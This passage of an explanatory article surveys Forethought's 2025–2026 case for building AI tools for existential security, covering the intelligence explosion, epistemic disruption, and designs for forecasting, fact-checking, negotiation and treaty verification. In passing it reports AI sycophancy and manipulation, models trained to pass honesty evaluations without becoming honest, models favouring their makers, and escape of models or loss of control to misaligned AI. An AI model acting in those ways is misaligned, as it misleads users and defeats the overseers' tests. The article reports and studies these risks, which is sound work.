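# AI tools for existential security: the 2025 case for building them before AI research is automated

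## What the 2025 writing was responding to

AI tools for existential security are applications that people build, or build sooner than they otherwise would, to lower the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. They include forecasting systems, software for negotiating and checking agreements, and AI that does research on AI safety. The name comes from *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper that Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published on 14 March 2025 at Forethought, a research group that studies how society might cope with very fast AI progress. Three days earlier, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also at Forethought, had published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a longer paper that supplies most of the background. Both papers start from the expectation that AI will do much of the research that now limits how fast technology advances, and both discuss what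 people should have ready by then.

### Automated AI research and the intelligence explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, in part or in full. It differs from automating most other jobs because it produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems do so much of this research that AI progresses far faster than before.

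MacAskill and Moorhouse call the mechanism a software feedback loop. AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, and the improved systems make further improvements, all of which can happen without new chips. But progress could slow if each generation achieves a smaller gain than the last. For example, the first digital researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which then manages only a 1.5-fold gain, and the generation after that even less. For growth to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must yield at least a doubling of software performance, over many doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that AI research meets this condition at roughly even, based on past efficiency gains in several kinds of software.

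A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), distinguishes two ways AI can get better at AI research. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. For example, a million AI programmers are of limited use if a handful of people must still choose every experiment. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

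There is no agreed way to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. In October 2026 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still found no common measure of research automation, although AI companies were reporting that AI sped up their own research. Interest in the possibility of an explosion has grown since March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse complained that few decision-makers had recognised it. Eighteen months later Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

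### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI matches human researchers, fairly ordinary growth in AI would produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten. This is their best-known claim, and it does not depend on the feedback loop.

The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends increase the number of AI workers the world could run at that level about 25-fold a year, which they describe as roughly 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort. That figure comes from dividing the annual percentage increases (2,400% by 4%). Measured in doublings per year, the ratio is closer to 80. The smaller number supports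 the argument equally well, because total research effort need only come close to doubling every year for a decade.

That requirement comes from a standard family of economic growth models, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. An exponent λ below one means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other ("stepping on toes"). A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out ("fishing out"). With both drags in the model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must grow at least 600-fold over ten years to yield a century's worth of progress.

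Their cautious scenario far exceeds this threshold. It assumes that AI reaches human parity just as training runs stop growing for lack of power, that no software feedback loop takes hold, and that other gains slow down. Research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress at current rates. In the fast scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

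An obvious objection is that even very capable researchers must wait for drug trials and pay for laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which the cautious scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But they assume the size of that allowance and offer no measurement to support it. They also reply that progress is averaged across fields, so a decade could hold a century's worth even if medicine stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced far enough. The arithmetic seems right, but such progress would be uneven, and some dangers might arrive well before the slower fields could address them.

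Overall, they think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one.

### What would not speed up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates such a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this compressed history, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

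Accelerating technology is a worry because people and institutions would not keep pace. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But politicians would still serve fixed terms, treaties would still take years to negotiate, and ministers would read no faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the story, in which technology moves at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help a good deal, but someone would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it. Institutions have usually improved by trial and error, and the errors would leave too little time to learn that way.

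MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would bring a run of "grand challenges", their term for developments that force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They do not claim that rapid progress is worse than slow progress overall. The challenges include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, the moral status of digital beings, and epistemic disruption, meaning large changes, good and bad, in how people and societies work out what is true. They argue that some of these challenges will arrive before AI can help with them. This was a reply to a view common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that only alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) matters because aligned AI will then solve the other problems. Among other things, they recommend starting now to build AI tools for reasoning and collective decision-making,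 so that these are in wide use when the intelligence explosion comes.

### Existential security and the order of inventions

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt adopted that recommendation but narrowed its aim. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Existential security is a state in which that risk is low and stays low, so a civilisation that survives one dangerous decade and enters another just as dangerous has not reached it.

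The 2025 proposal draws on an older idea, differential technological development, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA does far more good if it is running before people can cheaply build a pandemic virus than if it arrives a year later. A related programme, defensive acceleration or "def/acc", calls for speeding up technologies that defend society. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their proposal as a specialised form of both. It is narrower than def/acc because it covers only AI and aims at existential security rather than the defence of society in general. It also concentrates on speeding up helpful technologies, whereas differential technological development includes slowing dangerous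 ones.

Within AI, they distinguish applications (particular uses of the technology) from paradigms (the underlying ways of building it). People can try to speed up or slow down either one, which gives four kinds of effort.

| | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | Bring forward uses that reduce risk, such as automated negotiation | Delay uses that add to risk |
| **Paradigms** | Back designs that look safer, such as language-model agents whose working people can inspect | Tax or regulate designs that look more dangerous |

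The 2025 paper recommends speeding up helpful applications, which it calls differential application development. It does not dismiss the other three approaches. It argues that slowing down risky AI belongs in the portfolio but is less promising and less neglected, partly because a delay needs broad agreement while anyone can build a useful tool.

They are more torn about paradigms. Later developers build on whatever foundations exist, so an early push towards a transparent design could have lasting effects. But rich companies tend to decide which paradigm wins, and backing a paradigm may speed up AI as a whole more than building a single application would. Paradigms and applications are also hard to separate, because an application in one generation of AI sometimes becomes the foundation of the next.

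### The texts, from 2024 to 2026

The immediate predecessor is Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), in which Lukas Finnveden argued for advancing AI's ability to understand and predict the world ahead of its other abilities. He had already given the reason in *Project ideas*: nobody knows whether AI that can analyse the coming problems will arrive before or after the AI that causes them.

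Two papers followed in March 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse surveyed the challenges and discussed AI tools as one of several ways to prepare. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote entirely about the tools, which they sorted into epistemic tools (for working out what is true and what is coming), coordination tools (for reaching and keeping agreements) and risk-targeted tools (for addressing one specific danger). They urged many people who work on existential risk to start working on such tools.

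Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*, published on 18 December 2025, widened the question of timing by asking which large effect of AI will come first. It sketches three possible paths. In the first, a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, and the world meets it with roughly today's institutions. In the second, AI transforms the economy first, and people learn by trial and error to live with autonomous AI agents. In the third, "epistemics first", AI begins by changing how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so societies may face the later shocks with better judgement, or with worse judgement if the systems mislead them. The article treats the order as something people can influence through what they fund and adopt. It expresses more confidence in the importance of the ordering question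 than in its tentative answers.

The next texts were aimed at builders. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), dated 5 February, introduces a series on tools that near-term AI could power. The series groups these tools into five clusters, ranging from checking public claims to monitoring secret agreements. One instalment, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, followed on 10 February and covers forecasting and scenario planning.

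Two further Forethought articles from 2026 are more worried. *AI for AI for Epistemics* asks what happens when AI does most of the work of building epistemic tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then produce strong ones quickly, and the hard part would be knowing which to trust. *The good, the bad and the ugly* considers how AI might improve people's grasp of the truth, damage it by accident, or help those who want to damage it. It concludes that improvement and damage could each be self-reinforcing. Forethought continued to publish on the subject in November 2026, with a piece by Cotton-Barratt on kinds of automated alignment work and one by Tom Davidson arguing that recent evidence for shorter AI timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

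### Four disputed questions

A reader might expect a decade of rapid change and slow institutional responses, and still doubt that anyone should spend a career speeding up the development of these tools. The doubts concern four questions, and Forethought's own writers concede something on each.

The tools might arrive in time without a deliberate push, since companies already have reason to build what sells. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that for some applications, such a push might speed up development by only weeks or months.

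The tools may not make people's judgement more accurate, because AI systems improve fastest where someone can check their answers, and people can't check the answers to many of the most important questions. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the "good, bad and ugly" article, *AI for epistemics*, objected that AI was improving quickly in mathematics and coding while helping little with philosophy or long-range strategy.

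Coordination tools that let rival governments strike a bargain might also help a small group gain and keep power over everyone else, a danger Forethought raised in the original paper.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede in the appendices that automating research in one area may help to automate it in others, so automating safety research could also speed up dangerous AI. Anyone who builds a tool for automating safety research would then have to weigh the benefit of having it early against the world's lost preparation time.

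## The case that epistemic disruption is a grand challenge

Epistemic disruption is an unusual entry on the list of grand challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's effect on reasoning will "likely be positive overall". AI will persuade people, check facts, make forecasts and produce its own arguments, and they see the challenge as reducing the harms and making the most of the benefits. They cover the subject briefly, and later writers have disputed several steps in their argument.

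### Four ways reasoning could get worse

The first harm is super-persuasion, meaning AI that can argue for any view more effectively than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that money is already available for this, since propagandists spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year and digital advertisers spend hundreds of billions. Advertisers also learn quickly which messages work, so they can keep improving them. Today, anyone who wants a skilled defence of a false claim has to pay for scarce lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. Once AI can write fluent arguments aimed at particular readers, anyone could have the equivalent of a large team of them, and people without strong defences may come to believe more falsehoods. This was a forecast in March 2025, but by mid-2026 *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported part of it as a result.

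The second harm is that people might respond to super-persuasion by refusing to let any argument move them. If a system can argue equally well for both sides of a question, the fact that its argument is convincing is little evidence of which side is right. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason for believing a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. So it makes sense for each person to be wary, just as it makes sense to distrust a photograph from an unknown source now that deepfakes exist. But wary people also shut out good arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people often keep their political and ethical beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument, and that the pace of an intelligence explosion would make it harder for decision-makers to judge between conflicting advice. Super-persuasion and stubbornness both make people's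 acceptance of an argument depend less on its quality.

Viral ideologies are sets of ideas that succeed because they spread well, whether or not they are true. The false claim that Jews murdered Christians for their blood lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Some of these ideologies persist partly because they require believers to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the practical need to survive has historically limited how wrong people could be. That limit could weaken as survival and success depend less on what people believe, while AI makes it possible to search deliberately for the ideas that spread best. Their own examples suggest that the limit was never very strong, at least when the false beliefs harmed people other than the believers.

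The last harm is a failure to act on important truths. AI-driven research could uncover facts as unsettling as heliocentrism or evolution once were, and some of them might require a complete change of plans. Institutions might ignore these facts out of inertia, because powerful groups benefit from the old methods, or because people have learned to distrust AI. This could happen without any deception, and as AI gets better at research, more such discoveries would be at risk of being ignored.

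### Three ways it could get better

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with AI that checks facts and arguments, and they acknowledge the limits of human fact-checking. The evidence is usually easy to find, but few people use or trust the organisations that present it, and people who accept a correction on one point often keep the worldview behind it. They are more impressed by Community Notes on X, where users write and rate short notes that add context to viral posts. The notes appear next to the claim, so readers don't have to look for them. AI could produce this kind of context much faster, and it could earn trust through a good track record or a voting system like the one on X. It could also point out subtle manipulation, including by other AI systems, and discuss a complicated issue for as long as someone wanted. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's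 belief in conspiracy theories.

Automated forecasting can earn trust more directly, because people can check forecasts against what happens. An AI system could build a record of well-calibrated predictions, so that events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might then trust the same system on controversial questions with no agreed answer. This is the weakest step in the argument. A good record on elections or interest rates is some evidence of good general judgement, but a system could forecast well and still give poor or slanted advice on ethics, where nobody can score its answers.

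The third and most ambitious benefit is "augmented and automated wisdom". AI social scientists could predict a policy's effects before a government adopts it, and AI advisers could help design better regulations and institutions. AI might eventually match or outperform people at philosophy, ethics and large-scale strategy, including how to handle an intelligence explosion. That would be the most valuable of the three benefits, but its quality would also be the hardest for people to check.

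### Whether users would choose honest models

MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic partly because they explicitly assume that, if AI companies compete openly, users will prefer honest, truthful and reliable models, and the pressure on developers will favour those traits. This requires users to have real alternatives, want the truth and be able to recognise it.

*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, an essay responding to the paper, disputes the second and third parts. Its author points out that social media companies already optimise for engagement over truth and that users keep choosing content that confirms their biases. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, is a current example of the same problem. The author expects that during an intelligence explosion, many people will choose systems that offer comfort and a coherent story. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic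 and Social Systems* (2026) also lists the reinforcement of existing beliefs as a threat.

The assumption seems most plausible where users soon find out that a model's output was misleading. A programmer whose code fails will try another model, but someone who gets a slanted account of a trade dispute may never find out, and may enjoy reading it. Market pressure could therefore make AI very reliable for everyday work but do much less to make it reliable for the political and ethical judgements that the grand challenges would require.

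### A separate challenge or a multiplier

MacAskill and Moorhouse list epistemic disruption alongside takeover and new weapons because better decisions would help with most of the other challenges, as well as with challenges nobody has yet foreseen. Nobody in 1925 could have written a plan for nuclear deterrence, but a society that reasoned well would have been better placed to make one when it needed one. Epistemic disruption may also arrive before AI can help with it.

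This argument seems to treat epistemic disruption as a multiplier, something that makes other dangers larger or smaller. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a grand challenge as a development where decisions about handling it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%, on a scale that runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. The definition sets no condition on how the change comes about, so a multiplier qualifies if its effect is large enough.

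The threshold is also low. If, for illustration, the other challenges carried a 20% chance of a disaster that would forfeit half the value on that scale, better collective reasoning would reach the threshold by reducing that chance to 19.8%. Epistemic disruption therefore belongs on the list if it affects the others even modestly. But being on the list is little indication of its size, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that it is as important as AI takeover.

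In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden made the much larger claim that his estimate of the probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He thinks most extinction risk comes from unforced errors, since nearly all powerful people don't want extinction and could probably stop the few who do. On this view, people mainly lack an accurate picture of the danger. But the reduction he describes assumes that people have good beliefs about takeover, which no set of AI tools could guarantee.

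Better reasoning would help less where people want incompatible things. Someone planning a coup may already understand the situation well, and an excellent AI adviser would improve the plan. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this danger "super-strategy", meaning AI that gives power-seekers better strategic advice than any human team could. So the multiplier can increase the danger, depending on who has the tools.

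*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats information disorder mainly as an amplifier of other risks. If people distrust emergency messages, for example, a government will find it harder to respond to a pandemic or a military crisis. The paper recommends measuring how information disorder affects coordination, and warns against treating the amount of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, instead treats the pollution of the information ecosystem as a risk in its own right.

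Epistemic disruption could do lasting damage even in a society that avoided takeover and war. Poor reasoning could lead that society to settle permanently on a mistaken view of, say, which digital beings deserve moral concern. But most of the case in the 2025 paper rests on the multiplier, so adding the full value of better reasoning to the full value of preventing takeover or war would count much of the same value twice.

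### Loops that could fix a society's course

Forethought's 2026 article on the good, the bad and the ugly adds a reason to act early. People with good information and reasoning tools can tell which new tools are worth having, so they improve further. People with bad information and tools may not be able to tell, and anyone who benefits from their confusion will try to keep them confused. Small differences at the start could therefore grow. Finnveden similarly argued in 2024 that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but can't see which methods lead to it if their judgement is poor enough.

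The article gives historical examples of both good and bad reasoning reinforcing itself. The Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment produced methods that helped people find even better methods. Cults often move members into shared housing and cut them off from sceptical relatives, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

AI could also add new feedback loops. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a report on market sentiment, which other AI systems pick up as news and spread further. The information that people and AI systems rely on then fills up with AI output. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop involving public trust. As checking claims becomes harder, more people give up trying to tell truth from falsehood and stop trusting those who do the checking. This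 makes fact-checking and peer review less effective when people need them most.

Forethought's writers accept that correcting forces, including people's ability to adapt to new kinds of deception, will stop the loops from continuing forever. They still think it fairly likely that societies will end up reasoning much better or much worse than they ever have. They suspect the process may be stronger on the bad side, where the damage could outpace people's ability to adapt. A very good outcome would depend more on the technology favouring defence against deception. They say they haven't explored this deeply, and they don't try to measure how strong any of the loops are.

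Cults isolate their members because contact with outsiders tends to break the loop, so a bad state should be harder to maintain where people have several independent sources of information. The danger of getting stuck would grow if most people came to rely on a few similar AI systems. This makes epistemic homogenisation, another risk in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, more serious, because it narrows what people know to whatever a few systems retrieve and emphasise.

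A society could also become stuck even if its members believe different things. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a scenario in which groups defer more and more to different AI reasoning systems. Each group hands its resources to its chosen system, and the systems then trade with one another. The Forethought article raises a darker possibility, in which elites keep an accurate picture for themselves and deliberately leave everyone else with a distorted one. In that case, the average quality of reasoning would be a poor guide to how well the important decisions go.

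### From disruption to collapse

*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* argues that "disruption" is too mild a word. Its author expects a systemic breakdown in how humanity decides what is true, even if researchers solve the alignment problem. He or she thinks each of the three benefits depends on a stability that an intelligence explosion would destroy. Community Notes work because users broadly agree on what counts as evidence. A forecasting system needs time to build a track record, and an intelligence explosion would leave little. People whose basic beliefs are under attack may be unable to tell whether AI is making them wiser or manipulating them, so some would accept everything it told them and others would reject it all.

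The essay also describes stranger pressures. AI might imitate dead relatives convincingly enough to give advice in their voices, or claim to know people's preferences better than they do. Some people might use technology to enhance their minds, leaving those who refuse unable to understand public decisions. The essay compares their position to that of children in a world run by adults they can't understand.

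The author later added a note giving 70% confidence that epistemic collapse will occur during an intelligence explosion and 30% confidence in the essay's specific claims. The author also described much of the original language as overly dramatic and not carefully reasoned enough. The two figures are compatible, since someone can expect collapse without being confident about how it will happen. But the specific claims make up most of the essay's argument for collapse, so readers have little reason to adopt the 70% figure. In March 2026 the author added that Forethought's designs for epistemic tools looked very promising and that society would probably avoid collapse if it managed to implement them, which the author called "a big if".

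*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sober version of the worry. Its thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, Brian Christian, Kellin Pelrine, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. The last three ran the conspiracy-theory experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite as a hopeful sign, and they have seen AI improve beliefs as well as distort them.

Yang and colleagues describe three mechanisms and review the early evidence for each. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, either because someone uses it that way or through accidental effects such as sycophancy. Second, people can hand over their thinking to AI, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Yang and colleagues think AI is different in kind from the earlier tools people have offloaded work to, and could weaken the abilities it replaces. This goes beyond the four harms in the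 2025 paper, because someone can lose the habit of reasoning even when every answer they get is correct. Third, people and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems also learn from other AI systems. Yang and colleagues think this is already making ideas more alike, and that it might eventually split people into groups with little in common.

They expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. They also think AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for better reasoning, though not by default. In their view, the ability to handle other risks may depend on how well institutions withstand the damage. Their argument is close to the multiplier argument in MacAskill and Moorhouse, but less optimistic about what happens if nobody intervenes.

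### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think that fears about misinformation are exaggerated. They argue that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce before AI, so making them easier to produce changes little. In their view, falsehoods have limited effect because people mostly seek out those that suit what they already believe and discount claims from sources they don't know. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two pieces by the philosopher Dan Williams. In 2022 he argued that the focus on misinformation leads people to misunderstand why bad information is believed. In 2023 he attributed bad beliefs to self-deception and group loyalty among intelligent, vigilant people.

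A reader who recommended Williams's work made a related argument in reply to *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*: people are freest to hold wild beliefs when those beliefs don't affect their own lives. A young-Earth creationist can be wrong about geology with little consequence, but almost everyone knows which side of the road to drive on. The reader added that people already take most of their knowledge on trust, yet can still examine a source's reasoning and warn others if it is bad. This is a good reply to the prediction that people will stop trusting everything. It is less reassuring about grand challenges, because a mistaken view about AI weapons does almost no harm to the individual voter who holds it, even though a million voters who share it may decide a policy.

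*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes much of the sceptics' case: misinformation may not change people's views, and political and ethical beliefs are hard to shift. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI persuasion could still do harm by making people distrust useful AI tools, even if nobody believes the false stories. They still list super-persuasion as a concern, but they don't say how much weight it should carry if the sceptics are right.

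If demand and trust limit the effect of false stories, as the sceptics argue, they also limit the effect of AI fact-checkers, because the people who most need correction are often the least interested in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make much the same point about human fact-checkers.

The argument applies best to content from strangers, such as a fake news story in someone's feed, and less well to AI assistants, which people choose and may come to trust. A sycophantic assistant gives its users the agreement they already want, so demand and trust would help it mislead them.

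## The three kinds of tool and how each is meant to work

The benefits that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe all come from better reasoning, but better reasoning isn't always enough. Two AI companies may both understand that racing each other is dangerous and race anyway, because neither trusts the other to slow down. Even if they agree to slow down, someone still has to work out how to make their systems safe. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore sort helpful applications by what people have to do about a danger. Epistemic tools help people identify the danger and find a strategy, coordination tools help them coordinate on that strategy, and risk-targeted tools help them carry it out.

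The paper gives three examples of each kind of tool. It describes most of them in only a sentence or two, so the inputs and outputs in the table are partly inferred from those descriptions.

| Kind | Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Forecasting | A question about the future, past cases, current news | Probabilities, with reasons | Dangers that take people by surprise |
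| Epistemic | Collective epistemics | Public claims and the evidence for them | Corrections and ratings of sources | Misplaced trust |
| Epistemic | Philosophy | A moral or conceptual question, and people's views on it | Arguments, objections and possible answers | Subtle but catastrophic moral errors |
| Coordination | Negotiation | Each party's aims and limits, some of them secret | A deal for the parties to accept or reject | Good deals that nobody finds |
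| Coordination | Treaty verification and enforcement | The terms of a treaty and monitoring data | A finding on compliance, perhaps a penalty | Deals that fail for lack of trust |
| Coordination | Structured transparency | Sensitive records | The answer to an agreed question | A forced choice between mass surveillance and ignorance |
| Risk-targeted | Automated safety research | AI models, research questions, computing power | Safety techniques and test results | Loss of control to misaligned AI |
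| Risk-targeted | Information security | Software and records of who uses it | Repairs and alerts | Theft or escape of powerful models |
| Risk-targeted | Pathogen monitoring | Orders for synthetic DNA, samples from patients or sewage | Blocked orders and early warnings | A deliberate pandemic, or one that spreads unnoticed |

Forethought's later design sketches explain how several of these tools might work, though their writers expect the best versions may look quite different. All five clusters in the series concern reasoning or coordination, so the risk-targeted tools have no sketches of their own.

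### Seeing what is coming

"Ambient superforecasting", a design from Forethought, is meant to make a good forecast as easy to get as a search result. It is named after superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Many questions about the future are too vague to forecast. Someone who asks how good British AI will be in two years might mean the size of the industry, the quality of the best British model or the number of researchers. The system turns the vague question into several precise ones, looks up how often similar things have happened before, searches for recent information and gives each precise question a probability. It then explains the results in plain language and warns where the precise questions may not capture what the user meant.

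Scenario planning on tap is for people who want to know what could happen if they acted differently. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the system simulates what happens next hundreds of times. AI models simulate what each person or organisation would do, and another model, the "game master", determines the consequences. The user learns how often each outcome occurred and which moments led to it. But if the game master were wrongly biased towards governments always backing down, every run would repeat the error, and more runs would only make the wrong result look more certain.

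A third design automates open-source intelligence, which means analysing publicly available information. It combines a news report with what is on record about the people and organisations involved, and suggests what might explain their behaviour.

The philosophy tools are harder to picture. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine AI that helps people reflect on moral questions or tackles the questions directly. They also worry about AI systems' own philosophy, because a superintelligent system could do great damage by reasoning carefully from bad ethical premises. The closest thing to a design is "reflection scaffolding", a Socratic coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. It is one of five personal tools in *Design sketches for angels-on-the-shoulder*. The others are recommendation systems that suggest what users would endorse on reflection, courses built around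 gaps in a person's knowledge, briefings for people facing a decision, and "guardian angels" that warn users when they're about to do something they may seriously regret.

### Checking what people are told

By December 2025 bots were writing some of the Community Notes on X, though each note still needed approval from readers across the political spectrum. Forethought proposes extending the system to the whole web. One AI system would write a note, and another would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it helpful, so that the note could appear before a false story had spread. Readers' ratings would then test the predictions. Forethought estimated that this would cost one to ten cents a post at 2025 prices, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) describes how other large platforms had already begun to adopt features modelled on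 Community Notes, partly as an alternative to top-down fact-checking.

Rhetoric highlighting would catch smaller problems, such as a loaded phrase or a citation that doesn't support the sentence it follows. The system splits a text into claims, fetches the passages it cites, looks for known kinds of manipulation and underlines the worst cases. Running it separately for each reader would be expensive. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. Querying a model five times per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, would use three million tokens an hour. Forethought estimates that this would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps hundreds. It would be cheaper to check a text once for all its readers, or to give the tool to the writer before publication.

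"Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI models themselves. In a flip test, the evaluator describes a dispute between the model's maker and another company, then describes it again with the names swapped. If the model sides with its maker both times, it is biased. Similar tests can show whether a model changes its judgement to flatter the user. The results would go into public rankings, which would help journalists compare models and give developers a score to improve. Forethought suggests varying the tests, since developers might otherwise train their models to pass them without becoming more honest.

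Provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence. It might reveal that twenty articles rest on one press release, or that several sources cite each other in a circle. Nothing obvious prevents people from building this now, but mistakes would accumulate along the chain. A system that reads each link correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten links of a chain right.

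### Reliability tracking, step by step

People who make bold, wrong predictions rarely face consequences, because few listeners remember what they said. Reliability tracking would give listeners a record to consult when deciding, for example, how far to trust the head of a technology company.

The system first collects the executive's past public statements, then picks out specific claims, records when the executive made them and sorts them into statements of fact, predictions and promises. "Our model passed the safety test" is a statement of fact, "AI will design a new antibiotic by 2028" is a prediction, and "we will publish the results in June" is a promise.

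Next, a language model compares factual claims with primary sources and predictions with what happened later, and checks whether the executive kept each promise on time. Finally, the system publishes a separate score for each type of claim, along with the judgements behind it. A reader might learn that this executive describes existing products accurately but usually releases new ones a year later than promised, a difference that a general reputation for honesty or dishonesty would hide.

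Forethought estimated in 2025 that judging one claim might take thousands of tokens, and that a useful record of one person would need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. Assessing one person would therefore cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The upper end is expensive for a single reader but very little for a record that thousands of people can use.

Judging claims is harder than collecting them. For vague claims, Forethought suggests scoring each plausible reading and taking a weighted average. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust, or the system could mark the claim as controversial. Marking the claim seems better, because if users choose the sources, a politician's supporters and opponents could see different records, each confirming what they already thought. However, the record would then give no verdict on some of the questions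 people care about most.

Speakers would also try to improve their scores without becoming more reliable. They could delete old mistakes or predict only the obvious, so the system would need to track deletions and give some credit for saying something interesting. People with bad records would have a strong incentive to attack the tool, sue its makers or set up a more lenient rival.

Most people would probably never look up a record. Forethought's writers expect most of the benefit to come from speakers being more careful because they know journalists and investors will check. A tool with few users could still have a large effect if the right people used it.

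### Finding a deal

People who negotiate a law or a treaty often limit the number of parties and get through only a few full proposals, because each new draft takes a lot of discussion. In a podcast conversation with Moorhouse, Vaintrob described how each party could tell an AI delegate its preferences and what the delegate may reveal. The delegates would try a huge number of proposals on one another, then bring a promising one back for the people they represent to accept or reject. The delegates could also handle complicated packages, in which a party gives way on one issue in return for something it wants more.

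Secrets are another obstacle. If a buyer would pay up to 100 for something and the seller would accept 80, both would gain from a price of 90. But the buyer has reason to claim a limit of 85 and the seller to demand 95, so they may never reach a deal. A neutral AI mediator could hear both real limits in confidence, but the parties might still lie to it. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics shows that when each side privately knows what the item is worth to it, no procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part, unless an outsider subsidizes it. AI delegates could make bargaining take much less time and effort, but they couldn't remove the incentive to bluff.

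Forethought adds several related designs. Fast facilitation would show a group where its members agree and disagree, so it could reach a decision everyone can accept. A "magic network" would introduce people who could usefully trade or work together. "Arbitrarily easy arbitration" would settle disputes so cheaply that people could make agreements they would now avoid for fear of a long legal fight.

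### An inspector that reveals one answer

Structured transparency means letting someone learn an agreed fact from sensitive information without seeing the rest. Moorhouse's example was a source who wants to sell a story to a journalist. The journalist won't pay without knowing the story, but once the journalist knows it, the source has nothing left to sell. An AI system that both trust could read the story, tell the journalist whether it is worth the price, and then return to the state it was in before reading it. AI could also watch for people building weapons without passing on everything else it sees, or tell a developer how people use its models without exposing their conversations. One of the tools Forethought sketched would let citizens check on public institutions in a similar way.

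Treaty verification applies this to rivals. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that all sides may be happy with an agreement but refuse to sign it because nobody can check that the others will comply. Human inspectors could check, but they would also learn secrets. An AI inspector might work like this:

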